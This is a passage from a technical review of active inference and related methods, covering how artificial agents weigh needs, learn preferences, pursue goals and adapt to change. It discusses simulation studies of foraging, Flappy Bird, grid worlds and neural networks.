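3. That prediction sets a target for the level below, such as standing at the open fridge.
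4. Lower levels turn the target into predictions of how the muscles should feel, and reflexes move the body until the feelings match.
5. Once the fridge is open, the difference between target and observation is gone, and the next event in the sequence becomes the target.

A person's goal of standing at an open fridge lasts only a few seconds. It comes from their lasting need for food and their model of the kitchen.

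Higher levels can also shift the body's set points. Kelkar gives the example of fever, in which chemicals released during an infection raise the brain's target for body temperature, and the body then heats itself above normal. He warns that this arrangement is dangerous because a controller acting on partial information may push an organ past the point of recovery. His solution is to make signals such as pain and hunger require sustained effort to ignore, so that a person can fast, but only by constantly renewing the decision.

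#### When a goal outlives the need

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that a goal often persists after the need it serves has gone. For example, someone may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry, even though the goal of eating there is related to the need for food. They call this the "autonomisation" of goals and mention gambling as a case in which it becomes harmful.

In a simpler example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food normally stops if the food loses its appeal, for instance because the rat is full. But a rat given much more training keeps pressing. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the low level of the hierarchy that controls pressing has become so precise that higher levels, which register that the rat no longer wants food, cannot override it.

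The rat shows that behaviour can outlast its purpose, but this is weak evidence that the rat has acquired a new goal. On Pezzulo and colleagues' account, the rat no longer predicts or desires the food by this stage, and the lever triggers the movement. The diner is a better candidate because he imagines a future dinner and plans how to get it. But he may also want company or status, in which case he is serving another need and still choosing among fixed ones. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open whether their hierarchy would help in designing better autonomous robots.

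### Attending to a need or wanting its relief

Grimbly and colleagues tested two ways an agent might prioritize an urgent need. Their forager has to balance hunger, thirst and oxygen on a grid of 36 squares. It can attend more closely to the signal for the urgent need, or it can strengthen its preference for relief. Hunger and thirst each run from 10 down to a lethal limit at 0, and oxygen starts from 6.

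In the baseline version, the forager's reading of each need is correct 65 percent of the time. In the precision version, accuracy rises to 90 percent for the need the forager believes is closest to its limit, as a fraction of that need's range. Accuracy for the other two needs falls to 52.5 percent, so the sum of the three accuracies stays the same. The forager's model includes these changes, and the forager uses them both to estimate its condition and to plan.

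The preference version leaves the readings unchanged and changes the forager's preferences for food and water. The score for each is 15 minus the level the forager believes it has. With hunger at 4 and thirst at 8, food scores 11 and water 7. These scores are logarithms of preferred probabilities, so the forager prefers seeing food to seeing water by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If either level falls below 1, the other resource gets a score of −500. Oxygen has no score because there is no oxygen tile.

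Grimbly and colleagues ran the four combinations on eleven layouts of food and water, with eight random seeds for each. They measured survival as the fraction of a 120-step episode that the forager completed.

| Version | Survival | Change from baseline | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | | |
| Precision | 0.83 | +0.27 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Preferences | 0.67 | +0.11 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
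| Both | 0.94 | +0.38 | 0.18 to 0.56 |

Precision clearly helped. The effect of preferences alone is much less certain, because the interval runs from a small loss to a gain as large as the one from precision. Grimbly and colleagues noticed afterwards that preferences raised survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the baseline forager struggled, but lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. The researchers suspected that stronger preferences make the forager commit too heavily to one need, which helps a failing agent but harms one that is coping.

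#### Why better sensing helps

An earlier experiment by Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, helps explain why sharper perception is so useful to a forager that has to decide what to do. The world was slightly easier because running out of oxygen was not fatal and there were two tiles each of food and water. A forager that attended to its most urgent need completed 41 percent of its 60-step episodes, compared with 20 percent for one that spread its attention evenly. A forager that attended to its least urgent need did worse than either, so uneven attention was not enough by itself.

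When Grimbly and colleagues kept the sharper signal out of planning and used it only to estimate the forager's condition, about half of the benefit disappeared. Attention therefore helps partly by changing which plans the forager rates highly.

On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, a forager that always attended to hunger survived just as often as one that switched between needs. When hunger and thirst took turns as the main problem, the forager that switched did better by 23.5 percentage points. Choosing among needs helps mainly when the most pressing one keeps changing.

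#### The test on new layouts

Grimbly and colleagues then checked whether stronger preferences help most on difficult layouts. They generated 72 new layouts without seeing how the modified foragers did on them, and used separate runs of the baseline forager to sort them into 24 hard, 24 medium and 24 easy ones. They chose the analysis before seeing the results, and averaged the effect of stronger preferences across the conditions with and without the precision change.

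The prediction failed. On the hard layouts, preferences changed survival by −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.016. The gain was 0.059 on the middling layouts and 0.190 on the easy ones, the reverse of the expected order, although the comparison between groups was not the main test. Over all 72 layouts, preferences raised survival by 0.080, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.118. This is better evidence that they help on average than the original eleven layouts provided. The combined effect of the two changes also exceeded the sum of their separate effects, by between 0.05 and 0.18.

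The forager's short planning horizon may explain why preferences made no difference on the hard layouts. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline forager typically survived for 0.083 of the episode, or ten steps, which is about how long a full forager lasts if it never eats or drinks. Grimbly and colleagues ranked these tied layouts partly by how far away the food and water were. The forager plans only three steps ahead, so if water is five moves away, none of its plans reaches it, and a stronger preference for water does not favor one plan over another. In the earlier experiment, every version of the forager failed on the layouts where the farther resource was six squares from the start. Grimbly and colleagues have not tested this explanation, but running the same layouts with a longer horizon would test it.

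### A well-fed agent knows less about hunger

The forager also has to learn how its readings relate to the state of its body, which it does by counting how often each reading occurs with each level it believes it has. Neither change directly affects the counting rule, but changing the preferences affected what the forager learned, because the forager then experienced different conditions.

Foragers with changing preferences stayed further from danger. On average, the need closest to its limit was further from it than in the baseline, by 5 percent of that need's range, whereas precision alone made little or no difference. But in a separate, longer run, the share of need levels these foragers experienced was 7 to 12 percentage points lower. They knew their readings slightly better at the levels they visited. Because they had hardly any experience of the other levels (a forager that always drinks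 early never learns what its thirst signal looks like at level 2), their knowledge was worse on average over all levels.

This could matter in an emergency, because a forager that lost access to water would enter the states it had learned least about just when it most needed to estimate how long it had left. Grimbly and colleagues did not test this, and the food and water in these experiments never moved or ran out.

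An agent might avoid the problem by seeking out unfamiliar levels. None of these foragers did so, because Grimbly and colleagues left out the novelty term that rewards learning about the model. With that term, a forager would have had some reason to let itself get thirsty to learn what thirst is like. That would be useful in small amounts, but the least familiar levels are also the nearest to death.

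### What the designers still chose

The forager decides at each step whether to look for food, look for water or come up for air, without following a preset sequence. But its designers supplied almost everything that determines this decision. They chose its needs and their limits, and gave it the map and knowledge of how its body changes over time. It learned only how to interpret its readings.

The designer's most influential choice may be how to compare one need with another. Suppose an agent with squared deficits, as described earlier, has a hunger deficit of 2 and a thirst deficit of 3. A unit of food is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and a unit of water is worth 9 − 4 = 5, so the agent drinks. If the designer had measured hunger in units half the size, the same hunger would be a deficit of 4, and the same food would reduce it by 2. Food would then be worth 16 − 4 = 12, so the agent would eat instead,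 even though its body was in the same state.

Grimbly and colleagues' precision rule, which sets urgency, has a similar effect because it measures how depleted a need is but not how fast it is falling. If the forager is under water with 3 of 6 units of oxygen and 4 of 10 units of thirst left, thirst counts as more urgent because it is 60 percent depleted and oxygen only 50 percent. But oxygen falls by two units a step under water and will cross its limit in two steps, whereas thirst would take four even if the forager drank nothing. The planner can still detect the danger because it predicts the levels over the next three steps, but the forager will be attending to the wrong signal as it plans.

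Animals do not choose how to weigh their needs either. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the set points and exponents in their formula, and so how strongly hunger weighs against thirst. But those weights have had to work in actual bodies, since a species with badly wrong ones would not last. A designer can test a few rules on a few layouts and may not notice that a different rule would have been better.

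The agent could do some of this work itself. Grimbly and colleagues wrote their rule for attention by hand, and they say the next step is to find out whether an agent would learn the same rule on its own. A forager that learned its own rule might put air before water in situations its designers never considered.

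## Agents that learn their preferences, and agents that have none

An agent that learned to put air before water would still have only the needs its designers gave it. An agent with the strongest degree of goal choice forms new goals or changes the ones it has. One way to attempt this is to let the agent learn its prior preferences from experience instead of having designers specify them. A more radical way is to leave preferences out and have the agent protect something more general, such as its control over what happens next.

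### Preferring whatever happens most often

The simplest way to learn a preference is to count. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, tried this with an agent that plays Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes while the screen scrolls at a constant speed. The bird falls if it stops flapping and hits a pipe if it flies aimlessly. The game normally awards a point for each gap, but they hid the points from the agent. The agent received the bird's height and speed, the positions of the next two pairs of pipes, and a signal that was 1 while the bird was in the game and 0 when it was not.

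The agent stores the last 20 readings of this presence signal and works out θ, the fraction of them that were 1. It then uses θ as its preferred probability of being present. With v for the next reading:

surprisal = −[v ln θ + (1 − v) ln(1 − θ)]

| Past frequency of presence | Surprisal of presence | Surprisal of absence | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | Presence |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Neither |
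| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.223 | Absence |

The formula doesn't favor presence over absence, since an agent that is always absent has a surprisal of zero, just like one that is always present. The bird came to prefer staying in the game because even its first, unskilled games lasted roughly 19 to 62 steps, and each step added a 1 to its record. Nineteen steps of presence and one of absence give a θ of 0.95, which makes absence far more surprising than presence. As the bird learned which movements kept the signal at 1, it crashed less often, which raised θ and strengthened the preference.

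The agent learns to prefer what it observes often, whether or not it is beneficial, as with the man who keeps losing his keys. If the game were so hard that every bird crashed on its second step, the agent would observe the bird as absent about as often as present, and it would have no reason to learn to fly.

Ovalle and Lucas chose both the rule that turns frequency into preference and the signal it applies to, presence. They acknowledge that their model assumes the agent can measure its own integrity, and that nobody has a principled way to decide what an artificial agent's internal condition should consist of.

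An earlier method, surprise-minimising reinforcement learning or SMiRL, applies much the same rule to everything the agent observes. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, had agents alternate between fitting a probability model to their past observations and improving their policy so that later observations would be more probable under that model. The agent maximises the expected value of:

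Σ γᵗ ln p_θₜ(o_t)

Here p_θₜ is the model at time t, and γ discounts later steps. Such agents learned, without any reward for the task, to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and to escape enemies in a maze.

An agent seeking predictable observations learns such active behavior because these worlds keep disrupting it. A humanoid that something keeps pushing has to work to stay in a familiar position. The same agent would have no reason to leave the dark room. Ovalle and Lucas also point out that, in the SMiRL environments, the observations an agent happens to start with tend to be associated with doing well. They tracked presence separately because an agent in a fast-changing scene may not find, in what it sees, the regularities that would let it survive.

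### Agents that came to like grey walls

In both of these methods the surroundings do much of the work that a designer would otherwise do. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, varied the surroundings to see what an agent would come to prefer. Their agents first learned a model of their world, which the researchers then froze so that only the preferences could change. Every state began with a count of 1, and after each episode the agent updated the counts:

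new count = old count + α × number of times the state occurred

The learning rate α determines how quickly preferences form. A state's preferred probability is its share of the total count. Suppose α is 1 and the only two states are facing a wall and facing a floor tile, each with a starting count of 1. An agent that faces the wall eight times and the tile twice ends with counts of 9 and 3, so its preferred probability of facing the wall rises from 0.5 to 0.75. It then has a reason to face the wall more often, which raises that count again. Only its curiosity, which is still part of the expected free energy, counteracts this.

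One of their worlds was a 16-by-16 grid of ice with holes in it and the usual rewards removed. They measured exploration by how far apart an agent's paths were in different episodes. When the map never changed, agents that learned preferences over states settled in a small area, and their preference for it grew more and more certain. When the map changed every 20 steps, they roamed furthest. When it changed at every step, they stopped roaming and headed straight for one of two places, whatever the map looked like. Agents that instead learned preferences over kinds of tile mostly came to prefer the ordinary ones, which covered most of the map.

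In a second world, a three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of coloured tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. Those that started next to a wall tended to stay there. This behaviour closely resembles the dark-room problem, except that no designer gave these agents a preference for dull places. Sajid and colleagues attribute the behaviour to how quickly the counts for grey walls grew, how few distinct states the room contained, and how well the agents could already predict it.

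Sajid and colleagues write that leaving out the reward means giving up control over the agent's behaviour, since the reward was the designer's only clear way to tell it what to do. They would not use the method for autonomous vehicles unless somebody first established precise preferences under supervision. They decided how their own agents would form preferences but not which preferences would result, so an agent could end up preferring something like grey walls.

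### A sticker on the arm

Learned preferences can also lead to behaviour that looks much more purposeful. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, simulated an infant that finds a sticker on its arm. They split the agent's preferences into two parts:

p*(o) = p*(o_E) × p*(o_I)

A designer fixes the first part, which covers observations that the agent must maintain to survive, such as its battery level. The second, which they call the self-prior, is a record of how often the agent has had each bodily sensation. They left the first part out of their simulations to see what the self-prior would do by itself.

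In the simpler of two simulations, the agent's right hand could move between five positions, three of them on its left arm. Each of those three had a touch sensor that responded to the hand or to a sticker. At first, the agent preferred all 40 possible combinations of touch and hand position equally, and it ignored a sticker. It then moved at random for 10,000 steps and learned that when a sensor on its arm detects a touch, its hand is usually at that position.

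The researchers next put a sticker at position 1 while the hand was at position 4. The agent felt a touch where its hand was not, which was very improbable under its self-prior. It reached for the sticker, because that would bring the touch and the hand back to the same place. When the researchers moved the sticker to position 3, the hand followed.

They then left the sticker at position 3 while the agent moved at random for another 20,000 steps. The agent got used to it and no longer reached for a sticker there in any consistent way, though it still reached for one at position 1. Curiosity cannot explain any of this, because the agent already had a perfect model of its environment and could learn nothing more about it by touching the sticker.

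This agent gained and later lost a goal through experience alone, so it comes closer to forming its own goals than a forager with three fixed needs does. Like the robot whose habits sustained themselves, it needed no reward. But every goal it can have is a version of one rule, which is to make things feel as they usually do. Kim and colleagues wrote that rule, and the agent cannot revise it.

The researchers also influenced what counted as usual. Their second simulation had continuous arm movements and an 80-by-30 patch of touch sensors. The agent reached for the sticker and kept touching it until it came off, which could happen after ten steps of contact. Half of the episodes included a sticker, but the researchers selected the self-prior's training data so that only about 5 percent did. They did this because the training ignored the order of events, which made gradual changes hard to study.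 If the agent had learned from everything that happened to it, stickers would have been much more familiar, and it would probably have responded to them less.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might explain social behaviour. In a well-known experiment, infants opened a cupboard for an adult who was struggling to put magazines away. The paper suggests the infants may have been restoring a scene they had often watched, in which the door opens and the magazines go in. If so, a child who had mostly seen adults fail to open cupboards should be less inclined to help, and an experiment could test this. Most people would also expect a child's concern for the adult to matter.

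### Planning backwards from an endpoint

The sticker is within reach and the agent can feel it. A goal beyond an agent's planning horizon, like the forager's distant water, is harder to pursue. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, deal with this by working backwards from the goal:

1. Start with the intended state.
2. Find every state from which the agent could reach it in one move.
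3. Find every state from which the agent could reach one of those, and repeat until the set includes the agent's present state.
4. Penalise any next move that leads outside the set found just before that one.

If the agent is 12 moves from its goal, the fourth step rules out every state from which the goal is more than 11 moves away. The agent then chooses its action with:

P(u) = σ(−G − H)

G is the expected free energy of each action u, H is the penalty, and σ turns the scores into probabilities. Friston and colleagues use "intentional" only for behaviour that aims at an endpoint in this way.

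They tested the method on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges four coloured balls on three pillars to match a target. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, and both looked only one move ahead. One agent preferred to see the balls in their target positions, and it solved problems of up to four moves. The other also planned backwards, and it solved all 100, some of which took eight moves or more.

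An agent can still have preferences about the route. In a maze with forbidden squares, an agent with a mild preference for permitted squares cut across a forbidden one on its way to the target. When the researchers strengthened the preference, the agent took a longer route that avoided every forbidden square.

In each case, Friston and colleagues chose the endpoint. They compare this to telling a child what is expected of her and letting her work out how to do it. They say designers usually specify the intended states but an agent could learn them, a possibility they leave for later work. Their "intentional behaviour" is therefore a much better way of choosing how to reach a goal, the weakest of the three degrees, and it works equally well whoever set the goal.

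Their simulation of the video game Pong includes an agent that seems to have no goal, since it has no intended state and no reward for hitting the ball. The simulation imitates a 2022 experiment in which neurons growing in a dish controlled the paddle. Whenever the agent missed the ball, it received random noise. On a board five squares by six, it learned within about two simulated minutes to return the ball up to seven times in a row, because it had learned that missing led to observations it could not predict, and expected free energy penalises such ambiguity. On a wider board it managed at most four returns. When "hitting the ball" was added as an intended state, it played the wider game fluently after three minutes.

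The agent without an intended state still learned what the experimenters wanted, because they chose to follow each miss with noise. If noise had followed each hit instead, the agent should have learned to keep its paddle away from the ball.

### Agents that set themselves exercises

Researchers in reinforcement learning have gone further in letting an agent pick its own endpoints. An autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", invents goals, practises them and checks whether it has succeeded. It learns a single policy that takes the current goal g as an input, and tries to maximise:

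E_{g ~ p(g)} [Σ γᵗ r_g(s_t)]

The reward r_g measures success at goal g, and p(g) is how often the agent sets itself that goal. A common choice of p(g) favours goals at which the agent is improving. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup 95 percent of the time, the same as last week. Its success rate at stacking two blocks has risen from 20 to 40 percent, and it has never managed to tie a knot. The robot would practise stacking until it stopped improving, then move on, perhaps to three blocks.

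An agent can also find goals in its failures, by treating the result it got as the one it was trying for. Rafiee and Sutton cite a method for this that Andrychowicz and others published in 2017. If a robot arm tries to push a puck to one spot and the puck slides to another, the arm can learn from the attempt as though the second spot had been the target. It can then push the puck there on purpose if that becomes the goal. Rafiee and Sutton count both this method and rewards for learning progress as steps towards standards that are more the agent's own.

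An agent of this kind chooses its own goals, which the forager cannot do. But its designers normally supply the range of possible goals, the test for success, and the rule for choosing between goals. The arm may set itself thousands of target positions for the puck, but it will never set itself the goal of finding out what the puck is made of unless somebody has given it a way to represent that goal.

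A curious agent can still depend on others for its goals. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, simulated a wheeled robot with an arm that learned to follow short commands, such as pushing a red pillar forward. A tutor issued the commands, and the robot received a reward for carrying them out. It trained on 60 of the 180 possible sentences. With a drive to seek informative sensations, it then carried out 85.1 percent of the commands it had never practised, compared with 41 percent without that drive. Twice as much training raised the lower figure to 80.8 percent, so curiosity mainly made the robot learn faster. The tutor also named any goal the robot reached by accident, which let it learn from its mistakes much as the arm with the puck does, but the tutor still decided which goals counted.

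### Keeping control and keeping options open

An agent could also have no particular goals and act only to stay in a good position to pursue some goal or other. Biehl, Guckelsberger and Salge (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, showed how to fit such motives into active inference. The agent still infers the state of the world and uses its beliefs to evaluate possible actions, but it scores them with a different measure instead of expected free energy.

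One candidate is empowerment, the amount of control an agent has over what it will observe:

empowerment = max I(aⁿ; o_{t+n}) = max [H(o_{t+n}) − H(o_{t+n} | aⁿ)]

Here aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and o_{t+n} is the observation that follows it. I is the mutual information between the two, or how much one reveals about the other, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the action sequences. Empowerment is high when the agent could reliably bring about many different observations through its actions.

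An agent on a grid can see which square it is on, and it can move up, down, left or right, or stay. In the middle of the grid, one action can put it on any of five squares, so its one-step empowerment is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, which leaves three squares and an empowerment of 1.10 nats. If the floor were so slippery that every action sent the agent to a random square, its empowerment would be zero, because its choice of action would not affect where it ended up.

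This score is closely related to expected free energy. Kiefer discusses an earlier argument that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all policies carry equal risk, so preferences do not affect which policy the agent chooses.

An empowered agent keeps its options open but need not use them. The maximum occupancy principle goes a step further, since it has the agent use as many of its options as it can over its whole future. The value of a state s is:

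V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (H(a | s_t) + β H(s′ | s_t, a_t))]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is. The number β sets the weight of the second. If β is 0, an agent that chooses evenly among five actions receives 1.61 nats per step. If γ is 0.99 and the agent could do this forever, its value would be 161. A dead agent makes no choices and receives nothing.

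Such an agent can end up looking for food although nobody told it that food is good. With β at 0, the best policy is:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(γ E[V(s′)])

When the agent has just eaten, all its moves lead to states of similar value, so it picks among them almost evenly and wanders. When it is close to starving, a move towards food may lead to a state worth 100 and a move away to one worth 90, which makes the agent about 20,000 times as likely to move towards the food as away from it. On this account, animals eat in order to go on exploring, which Kiefer describes as an inversion of the usual view that they explore to find rewards.

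### Two places to eat

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the three kinds of agent in the same five-by-five grid, with a food source in each of two opposite corners, eight moves apart. The agent can hold up to 30 units of energy and loses one at every step. A full source gives it 15 units. At each step, a full source has a 20 percent chance of becoming empty, and an empty one has a 20 percent chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only when it is standing on it. Elsewhere its readings are no better than chance, so it must rely on its beliefs. An agent whose energy reaches zero dies and cannot move again.

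The occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the two corners. It roamed widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent went to one food source and stayed next to it. The empowerment agent also reached one source and explored only a little around it.

The behaviour of the active inference agent depended heavily on d, a number that determines how strictly it follows its scores. At d = 0.5 it often took actions that scored badly, wandered over most of the grid, and survived for 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it almost always took the best-scoring action. It then spent 99.8 percent of its time on one food source and survived for 4,883 steps. (Even an agent that never leaves the table will starve eventually, when the source happens to stay empty for too long.)

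Since an agent that takes fewer risks naturally explores less, the fairest comparison is between agents that live about equally long. The active inference agent came closest to the occupancy agent's lifespan at d = 0.8:

| | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more squares from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

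The occupancy agent made more trips than the active inference agent at any value of d. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that it both explores and survives, whereas an active inference agent does more of one only by doing less of the other. The results in this world support that conclusion, but the occupancy agent had a much shorter lifespan than the most cautious active inference agent, so anyone who cared mainly about survival would choose the latter.

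The design of the world also affects the result. The active inference agent faces the ambiguity of a coin toss, 0.69 nats, unless it stands on a food source. With γ at 0.99, avoiding that ambiguity forever is worth about 69 nats, so the agent has a strong reason to stay there that has nothing to do with hunger. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect it to explore more widely in a richer world, where many places would have uncertainty to resolve.

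The result for empowerment is weaker still. That agent looked only five steps ahead, so from one source it could not foresee reaching the other. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant comparing nearly ten million sequences of actions instead of 3,125, which the researchers judged to be too much computation. The other two agents looked effectively about 100 steps ahead. An empowerment agent with a longer horizon might well travel between the corners too.

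### Was survival really left out?

The occupancy agent avoids starving even though it has no prior preferences. This would be remarkable if its designers had built in nothing about survival, but the way the simulation treats death may already favor staying alive.

For the active inference agent, survival is plainly part of the design. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave it the same preference for every position and energy level except zero energy, to which they assigned a value of one in a million. They also had to specify the total cost of dying. A dead agent stays dead, so the cost that follows from that preference is:

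−ln(0.000001) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1,382

They used 100 instead, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37, and their appendix explains why. At 1,382, the agent lived far longer but hardly explored and behaved almost mechanically. At zero, for most of the lower values of d, it rated near-starvation above being well fed, because a living agent keeps being penalised for ambiguity while it is away from the food and a dead one would not be. At 100, it both survived and explored. So at low values of d, how much this agent explores depends largely on a number that the researchers picked because it gave interesting behaviour. At high values of d, that number hardly matters, so it does not explain why the strictest agents stayed beside their food.

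The occupancy agent has no such number to adjust. Death has a value of zero because a dead agent has only one available action, staying where it is. Zero is also the lowest possible value, since the entropy of a choice is never negative. Death is therefore the worst outcome for this agent, just as it is for an active inference agent with a strong enough preference against it. The designers brought this about by removing the agent's other four actions when it has no energy. If they had let it keep moving at zero energy, every state would have had the same value and the agent would have had no reason to eat.

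Kiefer argues that treating death as a state of zero entropy is plausible only in toy worlds. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its parts disperse, leaving a state of much higher entropy. An agent that only maximised entropy ought to find death attractive. Suppose that β is 1 and that a dead agent's remains are equally likely to be in any of 1,000 arrangements at each step. Death would then yield 6.9 nats per step, compared with 1.61 for a living agent that chooses freely in a predictable world.

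Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to 0, so their agent counts only the variety of its own actions. This avoids the problem, because scattered remains take no actions, but it also illustrates Kiefer's argument. To count only the agent's actions, someone must first divide the world into those actions and everything else. He thinks this division plays the same role as an explicit preference for survival in active inference, and he likens it to giving the agent a sense of self. An organism makes and maintains that boundary through its own activity, whereas the occupancy agent's designers draw it when they set up the task.

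The occupancy agent still has the advantage that its designers did not have to decide how bad death is compared with boredom or uncertainty, because that follows from the choices the agent would lose. In a physical robot, they would not even have to specify that a flat battery removes those choices, since the motors would stop anyway. They would only have to give the robot an accurate model of what happens next. But an accurate model would usually include somebody recharging it. A robot that expected to be recharged within ten minutes would expect to lose only ten minutes of choices by running flat, so it would have little reason to avoid running flat.

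## Surviving when the environment changes

If the person who recharges a robot leaves, the robot's model becomes wrong, and it may let its battery run flat and stop for good. An agent with needs has to detect changes like this and adjust while it can still act. The adjustment it needs depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example for a delivery robot | What the agent must do | Method in active inference |
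|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | The battery runs down | Revise its estimate of the state | Belief updating |
| How the world works | An ageing battery starts to drain twice as fast | Learn the new pattern and discount the old one | Estimates of volatility, and forgetting |
| Which variables and actions exist | The building gets a lift | Add parts to its model or remove them | Structure learning |
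| What the agent needs | A new motor burns out at 70 degrees instead of 90 | Change what it seeks or avoids | Revision of preferences or set points |

Revising preferences is the least developed of these methods.

### Changes the model allows for

An agent's beliefs adjust quickly to a change when its model already includes the possibility of that change. Suppose food is always on either the left or the right, and a forager's model gives it a 5 percent chance of switching sides between visits. On each visit the forager gets one smell, and 90 percent of the time the smell comes from the correct side. After 100 smells from the left, the forager is 99 percent sure that the food is there. One smell from the right lowers this to 65 percent, and a second lowers it to 16 percent. The forager would react the same way after a thousand smells from the left, because its confidence levels off at 99 percent.

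*Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, tested a change of this sort by swapping the positions of a goal and a hole during training. The active inference agent recovered after one episode because its model represented the swap as a switch between two contexts. The paper acknowledges that it compared the agent only with simple reinforcement learners, and that one of them might have done as well with some extra design work.

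The speed comes from the designer's foresight. Nothing in the forager's model would help it if the food moved upstairs.

### How long to remember

An agent whose model has no such switch must learn from counts. Suppose it keeps one count for each side, starting at 1. Food appears on the left 100 times, then moves to the right for good. The counts are now 101 and 1, so the agent must see food on the right 101 times before that count is higher and it prefers the right. If the food had been on the left 1,000 times, it would take 1,001 observations.

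The agent therefore adapts more slowly the longer it has lived. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) considers this growing confidence acceptable as long as the environment stays much the same. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) warns that old beliefs become entrenched unless the agent has some way to forget. The basic counting rule is still used, for instance in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026).

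Sales, Friston and colleagues (2019), in *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility*, add forgetting to the rule:

new count = old count + observation − (old count − 1) / α

Here the observation is 1 for the side where the food appears and 0 for the other side. Without new evidence, a count drifts back towards 1, and a smaller α makes it drift faster. The same 100 observations on the left now matter much less:

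| α | Observations on the right before the agent changes its choice |
|---|---|
| No forgetting | 101 |
| 34 | 23 |
| 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 |

Forgetting makes an agent do worse in a world that is random but stable. If food appears on the left on a random 80 percent of visits, the best policy is always to go left. An agent with α = 2 weights the latest observation so heavily that it always goes wherever the food was last time, and it finds food on only 68 percent of visits.

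No single value of α suits every environment, so Sales and colleagues let it vary. After each observation, the agent measures how much its beliefs about states have changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new beliefs. A large revision suggests that the environment has changed, and α falls towards 2. When revisions are small, α rises to as much as 34.

Suppose α is 34 when the food moves, and each new observation then disturbs the agent's beliefs enough to hold α at 2. The agent changes its choice after five observations instead of 23. A single stray observation would make it lose about half of its evidence but would not change its choice. Sales and colleagues intended this feedback as a model of the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that releases noradrenaline. In their simulations, agents with the feedback updated their models faster when the rules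 of a task changed.

Forgetting also renews curiosity. If every count decays, a patch that the forager has not visited for a while becomes uncertain again, and the novelty term gives the forager a reason to check it. This should help in a changing world, and there is some evidence that curiosity helps there. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) tested agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. When the payoffs switched during the task, active inference generally beat two strong rivals, Bayesian UCB and optimistic Thompson sampling. Both rivals explore deliberately, so this is better evidence for active inference's way of exploring than the maze results, because no rival in the mazes planned for what it would learn. However, the researchers set one parameter of an active inference agent after inspecting how it affected performance.

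### A network that changes its own learning rate

Earlier work tried to make adaptation matter to the learner itself. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained an ordinary neural network, not an active inference agent, to recognise handwritten digits. They made the digits affect the network's learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. A high learning rate, much like a low α, makes a network quick to learn new patterns and to lose old ones.

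Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. To decide, it simulated retraining itself on its recent images at the current rate and at the altered rate, and kept the rate that gave the higher accuracy.

The researchers then changed the meaning of the images, which is called concept shift in machine learning. They repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that every picture of a 0 might now be labeled a 9. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random, and ran each 20 times.

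With no swaps, the network with a constant rate was the most accurate. With up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data, the self-regulating network was only slightly worse. At 500 swaps per pass, or roughly one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance while the self-regulating one kept improving. When stable periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the self-regulating network raised its rate quickly when swaps became frequent but rarely lowered it afterwards, which may have hurt its accuracy in later stable periods.

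Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to vulnerability. They say their network has "skin in the game" because a misread digit can damage its ability to learn. Their published pseudocode doesn't fully support this. It changes the learning rate according to the network's classification of the digit, even when that classification is wrong. A misread 3 therefore has exactly the effect the network predicted. The network also tests both rates on recent data before choosing one, and this test could explain the whole benefit. A network that tested learning rates in the same way, but wasn't affected by the digits, would have been a useful control.

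Nothing in this experiment dies, either. At worst, the network learns badly. Man and colleagues did not compare their approach with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, such as Adam.

### Adding and removing parts of a model

Forgetting changes the numbers in a model but not which variables and actions it contains. If the building gets a lift, the robot needs a new variable for where the lift is and a new action for calling it.

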